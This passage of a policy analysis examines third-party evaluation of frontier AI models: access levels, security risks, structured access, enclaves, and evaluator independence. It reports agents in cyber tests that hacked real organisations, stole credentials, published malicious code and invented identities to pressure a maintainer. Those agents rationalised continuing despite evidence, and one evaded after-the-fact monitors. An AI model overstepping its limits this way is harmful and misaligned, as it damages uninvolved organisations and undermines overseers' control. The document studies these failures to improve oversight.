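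The value of deeper access depends on what limits the research. Lack of access is a major obstacle to studying sandbagging, models' unspoken recognition of tests, and the behaviour of agents inside a company, because the evidence is in activations and internal records. An evaluator studying whether a model helps amateurs make a virus may learn more from a careful trial with amateurs and a helpful-only model than from the model's gradients. AL1 access would be enough for that trial, but the evaluator would need more than four business days to run it.

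## What access can cost

Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but also things they could lose, leak or misuse. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert argue in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) that developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers. Google supported the project.

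"Security" here covers four risks, which affect different people: someone could steal a copy of the model, a rival could learn how the developer built it, someone could misuse a version without safeguards, or the test itself could harm a bystander.

### Theft of the model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the developer's most expensive product and can train away the safeguards that protect the public. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as high when evaluators can read the model's internals. They rate it as medium for black-box access because of distillation, which means training a copy on the model's answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. But any customer can attempt distillation, so it is a poor reason to keep out evaluators in particular.

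The best evidence that researchers' access can lead to a leak is the case of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave copies to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Evaluators of closed models don't normally get copies, however. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely.

### Secrets passing between rivals

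A competitor could gain a lot from learning how a developer filtered its data or trained its model, even without the weights. The developer bears nearly all of the loss from such a leak, and the public may even benefit if the leaked secret is a better safety method.

Grey-box access can reveal some secrets directly. Suppose a model computes 8,000 internal numbers and converts them into scores for 100,000 possible next words. Those scores can't vary independently, because they all depend on the same 8,000 numbers. Someone who collected the full set of scores for slightly more than 8,000 prompts could use this pattern to work out the figure of 8,000. Researchers have used this kind of method to extract part of a commercial model, so the evidence for this leak is good. However, one measurement of a model's size is far from enough information to build the model.

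Evaluators can learn much more from documents and conversations with staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. This is hard to prevent without losing some of the benefit of outside evaluators, who can recognise a flaw in one company's model because they have seen it in another's.

Hurel and colleagues give no example of an evaluator leaking one developer's secrets to another. Their closest case is a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. Developers' staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, so any leaks by evaluators would add to what developers already learn about each other.

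### Misuse of versions without safeguards

An evaluator with a helpful-only model and no filters could ask it for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and black-box access would be enough to do this. The access levels in the previous section describe how much evaluators can learn, which is a poor guide to how much they could harm the public. A researcher who can read the activations of a model that still refuses harmful requests may be less dangerous than one who can only chat with a model that has no safeguards.

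Criminals want such models. Hurel and colleagues cite one who used Anthropic's coding tool to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations, but this person was not an evaluator. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily come from third-party evaluations.

Honest evaluators could also have their accounts stolen. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to take large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen credentials, and accounts left open after a project ends, as problems that make every other risk worse.

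### Tests that reached real organisations

The strongest evidence of harm concerns tests that harm bystanders, a danger that Hurel and colleagues largely set aside in their May 2026 publication. They recognise that models can misbehave without an attacker, but they concentrate on malicious people and human error. Their main table rates each kind of access against each kind of risk, and it has no column for harm to bystanders from testing. By early August, three developers and the UK AISI had disclosed such harm or attempts at it.

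All of these incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. The testers had turned off the filters that stop ordinary customers from using the models for hacking, because they wanted to measure the models' full ability. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had built exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models were not supposed to have internet access in these exercises, but they did. AISI had deliberately given internet access to the models it was testing.

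The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's later alignment assessment, a statement by OpenAI (2026), The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Tester | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after failing to abort its task |
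| Irregular | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, in four runs; copied user data and deleted records |
| Irregular | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company |
| Irregular | Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
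| Irregular | Unnamed OpenAI model | Broke into a real website whose address matched its fictional target's name |
| Irregular | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a weakness in another organisation's service |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | Took 17 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to put malicious code into public software |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Took two unsanctioned actions, one of them using an access token that another developer's agent had left in public |

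In the most serious of AISI's cases, the agent researched an open-source project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the cases, but in several, harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The Irregular incidents went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and searched 141,006 test runs. It later realised that it had missed some transcripts, and found the January case in them. Two of the affected organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed the intrusions.

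Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester who ran 10,000 independent simulations would still have a 63% chance of at least one incident. At AISI, agents exceeded their limits in 10 of 122 runs, including nine of the 43 (21%) with Mythos 5. AISI had allowed internet access, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task appear impossible within those limits. The way a test is set up can therefore determine whether incidents are rare or common.

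### Who was responsible

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash between a fictional name and a real web address to human error. The company says it normally checks such names but missed this one because the site was little known. Irregular also says the issue began with a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its first three incidents involved three different scenarios.

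The developers share the blame. They supplied models without the usual filters, and Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, which nobody had checked. Anthropic mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests finished. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly questioned the company's monitoring and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

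The models' behaviour was also part of the problem. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, then changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It continued to take offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The faulty tests exposed this flaw, but to the detriment of organisations that had never agreed to take part.

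### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, and by 31 August it had resumed external tests under new conditions, which it set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards are now asked to commit to several practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
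- Have the model try to escape from the test environment beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that the challenge has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it.
- State what the model may attack, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
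- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and stop the run if it goes outside the agreed limits.

The advice about wording matters because a model told it has no internet connection has some reason to think that a real website is part of the simulation. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour.

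On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies higher-risk tests, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets requirements for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. AISI said it would require a justification each time a test used internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and check that tasks could be solved as intended.

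These precautions may make tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and a model that can't download tools may seem less dangerous than it is. Irregular still considers internet access necessary for a full test of hacking ability, according to Johnson's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (2026). Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a model that goes too far.

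Outside testing adds another set of computers to secure and another chance for two organisations to misunderstand each other. Because Irregular worked for several developers, its errors affected all of them. Keeping outsiders away would not remove the danger, though, since the Hugging Face attack began in an internal OpenAI evaluation.

### Structured access and on-site work

Structured access is the main protection against theft. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and evaluators send requests through an interface that allows only certain operations. The interface might return text for a black-box test, and for a white-box test it could also run an approved analysis of the activations and return the result.

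Limits on how much data can leave make theft even harder. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes in total. If an evaluator could take away only one gigabyte of results per project, a thief who filled that allowance with stolen weights would need 1,000 projects to copy the model. The limit would not protect a short secret, such as a description of the training method.

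Developers already use structured access for black-box tests of frontier models, including versions without safeguards. White-box testing of closed models through an interface was still a proposal in January 2026.

When information is too sensitive to send out, evaluators can visit the developer to see it. Charnock and colleagues describe rooms where visitors read documents under supervision, sometimes with an escort and a ban on connecting their own devices to wireless networks. Other industries routinely use such arrangements. METR and Redwood have already worked on frontier developers' premises, though an evaluator with some of an employee's access has much more freedom than a visitor in a reading room.

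### Accounts and vetting

A temporary account should give the evaluator only the access the project needs and expire when the project ends. The developer can log who connected, which files they opened and what they ran. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry, hardware security keys and regular checks for accounts that people have forgotten to close. These are ordinary security measures, but the researchers found that developers still made access decisions case by case, with no shared international standard.

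Logs can make evaluators less independent, because the developer can see which problems they are investigating. One solution would be to give the logs to a security team that doesn't work on the model and may open them only if it suspects misuse.

Vetting reduces the risk that a malicious person gets access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, checks people's identities before letting them use more permissive models for defensive security work. Hurel and colleagues point out that the programme doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation. Strict vetting could also exclude foreign or unaffiliated researchers, who may be the most likely to notice something new. Vetting does little to prevent accidents, as AISI's experience shows.

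### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can process data without letting the computer's operator read it. An evaluation inside one could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights, and the evaluator encrypts the test questions.
2. The enclave produces a signed record of the program it has loaded.
3. Both parties check that this is the program they agreed on, then release their decryption keys to the enclave.
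4. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions internally and runs the test.
5. It releases only the agreed results, such as a score for each topic.

In an enclave, the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer can't train the model to pass. Enclaves could therefore protect both the integrity of the test and the developer's property. For frontier models, though, they remain closer to a proposal than an established practice. Charnock and colleagues did not think tools of this kind were ready for reliable use at scale. The tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient on very large computations, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

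Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended research, because both parties have to approve each new program. Even an enclave that hid the weights perfectly would not stop an agent with internet access from attacking someone else's website.

### When a refusal is really about security

A developer may have a good security reason to refuse access and also be glad to avoid awkward findings. Outsiders can't know its motives, but they can examine the reason it gives by asking four questions:

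1. What could go wrong, who would suffer, and which part of the requested access would cause it?
2. Who already has that access, and under what conditions?
3. Has the developer offered a safer way to investigate the same question?
4. What would have to change before it allowed the access?

A developer's refusal to give researchers access is probably a security judgement if the developer can name a specific danger, applies similar restrictions to comparable people, and offers either an alternative or a realistic way to address its concerns. If it can do none of these, outsiders should treat the refusal as a way to avoid scrutiny, whatever the developer intended.

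Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations does well on this test. Real organisations had suffered break-ins, Anthropic briefly stopped its internal tests too, and it resumed external testing under stricter conditions, which it published. The halt would have done badly if Anthropic had used the same incidents to stop outsiders from reading old transcripts, since reading a transcript can't cause a model to attack anyone.

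Suppose a developer refuses to give evaluators log-probabilities because they might reveal the model's architecture. If it sells the same log-probabilities to customers, this reason isn't credible, because customers already have the information it claims to be protecting. The refusal is much more credible if the developer has also withdrawn them from customers and offers to run the evaluators' analysis itself. The evaluators would then have to trust the developer to run the analysis properly, though they could ask to observe it.

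OpenAI has let the UK AISI attack its safeguards against biological misuse as part of a continuing collaboration, so it would have trouble arguing that no outsider can safely do such work. It could still reasonably refuse an applicant with poor security, but it should then say what the applicant needs to improve or suggest another evaluator.

A developer might also cite security when it gives evaluators four days of access instead of twenty. Longer access does give a thief more time to extract information, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk from prolonged black-box access as medium. But a developer that trusts evaluators with an unsafeguarded model for four days should be able to explain why it can't trust them for longer. Often the real obstacle will be the launch date or a shortage of staff to help. Those can be legitimate reasons to limit access, but calling them security hides remedies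 such as starting earlier or hiring a coordinator.

Sometimes a developer can't publicly explain why access would be dangerous without helping attackers. It could then show the details in confidence to a government institute or another organisation that both it and the researchers trust, and let that organisation say whether refusing access is justified. If a developer won't do even that, outsiders have little reason to accept its word.

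## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

A developer that can refuse access can also grant it on conditions, and those conditions affect how far anyone should trust the resulting report. They concern the four decisions behind the independence requirement in ASPIRE:

- Selection and pay: who picks the evaluator, who pays for the work, and who can end it.
- Scope and method: which models, claims and periods the evaluator examines, and how.
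- Access: which systems, records and people the evaluator can reach.
- Publication: who decides what appears in the report, and when.

An evaluator is independent of a developer to the extent that the developer does not control who does the evaluation, who pays for it, what the evaluator can see and what it can publish. An evaluator can be largely independent in one respect and barely independent in another. For example, a university team with its own grant may need the developer's permission to publish, while a contractor paid by the developer may be free to publish anything but see only the records the developer selects.

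### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on selection and pay comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Many of them had to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years to test what would happen if plants lost that choice.

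They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants, to check the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these checks.

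Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was well above it. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants responded to the more honest reporting by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest fall relative to how much emissions varied between plants.

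The trial is strong evidence that auditors' reports can depend on who hires them, even when they measure something as simple as dust in a chimney. AI evaluators have much more room for judgement, so they could please a client without falsifying anything, for example by describing a result more mildly or attributing a worrying one to a fault in the test.

Other features of the trial carry over less well. The new rules changed several things at once, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the checks. Checking was also easy, because a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. No such limit exists for a model's tendency to deceive, and a second team might disagree with the first for good reasons. Frontier AI also lacks the many interchangeable auditors that Gujarat had. Finally, the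 plants had to admit their assigned auditor, and a regulator could penalise them for what the auditor found.

AI evaluation may also start from a better position. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, so it had no fee to protect. But a developer that never pays evaluators can still influence results by choosing which ones to invite. Suppose five honest evaluators, given the same evidence, would estimate the chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. Their average is 6.2%. If the developer invites only the two it finds most reasonable, and they are also the two most optimistic, the published average will be 1.5%.

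### Seven agreements

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had announced arrangements with three outside evaluators and OpenAI with four. The table draws on a Reuters report of Anthropic's terms, carried by CNA, and on the announcements by OpenAI and its assessors, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. It also includes details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the news outlets Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio.

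| Evaluator | Task and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices; six staff | Company hardware, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
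| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Test models, attack them, and assess whether they behave as intended | Unsettled in September; more limited than METR's in October | Unsettled in September; more limited than METR's in October |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Assess four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control; six staff for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
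| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Can publish after redaction, but not results about internal-only models |
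| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing model internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Checkpoints are versions of the model saved along the way.)

The developer chose the evaluator in every case. OpenAI often gets to approve individual members of the research teams as well, according to Mother Jones. A developer has a security reason to check who enters its offices, but the power to approve team members would also let it exclude a researcher known for harsh reports.

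Goodfire's arrangement is the least like a check on the developer. Its researchers will mainly help OpenAI's staff make safety improvements, which thezvi thought looked like contract work. That may be very useful, but a company that helps debug a training run is badly placed to judge whether the run was safe. The newsletter also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

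Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, so people reading a Faculty report on Anthropic would want to know whether any part of Accenture sells Anthropic other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron when it ignored the company's wrongdoing.

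### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow topic and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge. In the third, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

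SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a newcomer whose security habits nobody at Anthropic has seen. But it also gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient, because SecureBio knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether it moves up a tier. Anthropic hasn't said that a harsh review would count in SecureBio's favour. Publishing the requirements for each tier, including security and past accuracy, would make it harder for Anthropic to reward leniency.

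METR's terms are the best of the seven for an evaluator that wants to check the company itself. METR can examine the company's practices as well as its models, and UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The main gap in METR's access is model architecture, the design of the network. Architecture is a trade secret, but it can also affect safety, because some designs would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Without knowing the architecture, METR may be able to measure that effect but not explain it.

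Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but a bank can't choose or remove its examiners. Anthropic chose METR, and no regulator requires it to keep METR there.

### The talks over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators freedom to publish before they settled any terms. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the two companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said that Anthropic's discussions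 with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The ban seems a reasonable condition for deep access, although evaluators are scarce and each could work with only one developer at a time. Constant observation would do more damage, because employees are unlikely to speak candidly to an evaluator while a colleague listens.

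Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, and that it reserved a right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of the Reuters account. A company can give up approval of the text and still control much of it by defining "confidential" broadly. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

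Redaction is hard to police because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to hide its mistakes because of a specific training reward. Competitors might want to copy that reward, but if it is redacted, readers have to take the evaluator's explanation on trust. A partial solution is to publish the conclusion, say what kind of evidence is missing, and let a second evaluator with the same clearance confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

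Developers can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, though they said OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In its four-developer assessment, METR says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needed good working relationships. It removed some interesting supporting details without marking each omission. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication and commented on it, and METR made minor edits in response.

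### What Altman promised

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged employee-like access to match Anthropic. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's 16 November announcement did not mention this pledge. The announcement presented the agreements as part of the company's commitments under the White House accord.

Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI can give assessors checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and let them talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, described it as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

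Critics compared these terms with the access employees have in their ordinary work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Her point about Slack is strong because, in the Hugging Face case, some of the most important evidence concerned what staff knew and whom they told, which people discuss much more often in messages than in technical documents.

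thezvi found a larger gap: none of the four assessments asks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's task at OpenAI is also smaller than the one METR wanted. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI intends to be broader than their last one, but they have yet to settle its scope.

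OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and Transluce plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. But Altman's promise did not depend on such standards, and the November terms fall well short of employees' access, which is itself a rough standard.

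### Apollo Research's terms in practice

Apollo Research published the most detailed account of the conditions it works under. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to conceal anything merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluators may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, though they can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

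If an authorised engineer told Apollo Research that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo Research couldn't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It could look for independent confirmation in the logs, if it had access to them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. The public might then learn that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

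Apollo Research calls the right to describe these limits publicly an essential part of the pilot, and it used that right within weeks. In early December, its research chief, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving the promised access and had interpreted the whole scope of the assessment as "part of the training of one model", according to Infobae's Spanish-language article *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

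OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and they could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so readers can't tell exactly what the two sides disagree about.

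The narrower scope could matter a lot, depending on which claim Apollo Research is assessing. The four claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records from one training run could show that the run rewarded subversion, but not that other runs didn't, and they would provide very little evidence about how employees' agents behaved on ordinary work. Nightingale's researchers predicted in a memo that Apollo Research would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be honest, but it would leave OpenAI's claims unchecked after four months of work.

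### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. As thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It also said it agreed with the recommendations the three made afterwards and remained committed to outside evaluators.

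The researchers called the stated reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that in his final call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. OpenAI had not done so by November, when METR was among the four assessors.

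In an open letter, the three said they had worked within the norms of the time and had coordinated with board members and senior executives when communicating with outsiders. They also denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and had told an executive about it.

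The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published what its investigation found, and may have privacy or legal reasons for that, while the researchers have an understandable interest in defending their conduct. Whoever is right, the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An employee who gets a question from METR now knows that three colleagues with close ties to outside evaluators lost their jobs, and may not know which conversations broke the rules. Clear written permission for named employees to answer evaluators' questions would help, as would a company promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer within those terms.

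### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. The forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 consists of minimum operating conditions and a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. It requires that the company supplying a system have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR applied AEF-1 to its *Frontier Risk Report*.

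The Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets five conditions for embedded evaluation, and its signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, numbered more than 200 by October. AI Evaluator Forum asks for:

- Independence: no developer should own or govern the evaluator, buy significant other services from it, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Variety: developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
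- Transparency: evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should be time-limited and protect only certain critical interests.
- Protection from retaliation: evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- Access: evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and be able to talk to staff one to one.

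METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it falls short on access. The letter makes exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, whereas Anthropic also withholds information about architecture. Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are further from meeting the conditions, especially on candid conversations with staff.

The letter lets developers redact reports to protect "critical interests in intellectual property", which could cover nearly everything interesting about how a company trains a frontier model. A time limit on redaction stops a company from delaying a report forever, but it doesn't resolve disputes over what counts as critical.

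### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and give money to charities, how the charities fund evaluators, and how staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has given a lot of money to AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by oil companies' investors paid for the supposedly independent inspectors of BP and Shell.

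Bak-Coleman judges these ties by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test covers appearances as well as actual influence. Bak-Coleman expects some people to reply that particular donors have given their shares to charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. Giving away or selling shares would remove a direct financial motive, but not friendships, shared assumptions or career hopes.

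The oil comparison is less convincing about the direction of any bias. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a lenient report, but many donors in this network give because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they might prefer an alarming one. Shared funders may therefore distort what evaluators study more than what they conclude. If most of the money comes from people worried about models escaping human control, evaluators will study that more than, for example, discrimination in hiring, even if every report is fair.

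*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists more specific weaknesses in AEF-1. One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

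Bak-Coleman gives examples from METR. One of the evaluators in a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist didn't list the earlier job. Partly to METR's credit, Bak-Coleman learned of the Anthropic talks from METR's own disclosures. But it is hard to see why someone hoping to be hired by a company should be assessing it, and readers still have to guess how much the talks affected the assessment, even with the disclosure.

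AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds its shares. A small stake seems unlikely to change what Goodfire writes, but readers should know that Anthropic could profit from Goodfire's success.

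No checklist can resolve the problem of future access. An evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to be tactful this year, even if it takes no money and none of its staff wants a job with the developer. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The best evidence comes from METR, which has admitted that its relationships with companies affected what it contested and what it left out.

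The evidence does not support calling these evaluators captured. In May 2026, METR said publicly that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. Apollo Research publicly complained about OpenAI during its own pilot. Both organisations risked losing future access by speaking out. The remaining worry is that evaluators make smaller concessions, such as softening an adjective or leaving a redaction unchallenged, which outsiders can't see and which may add up over many reports.

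### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

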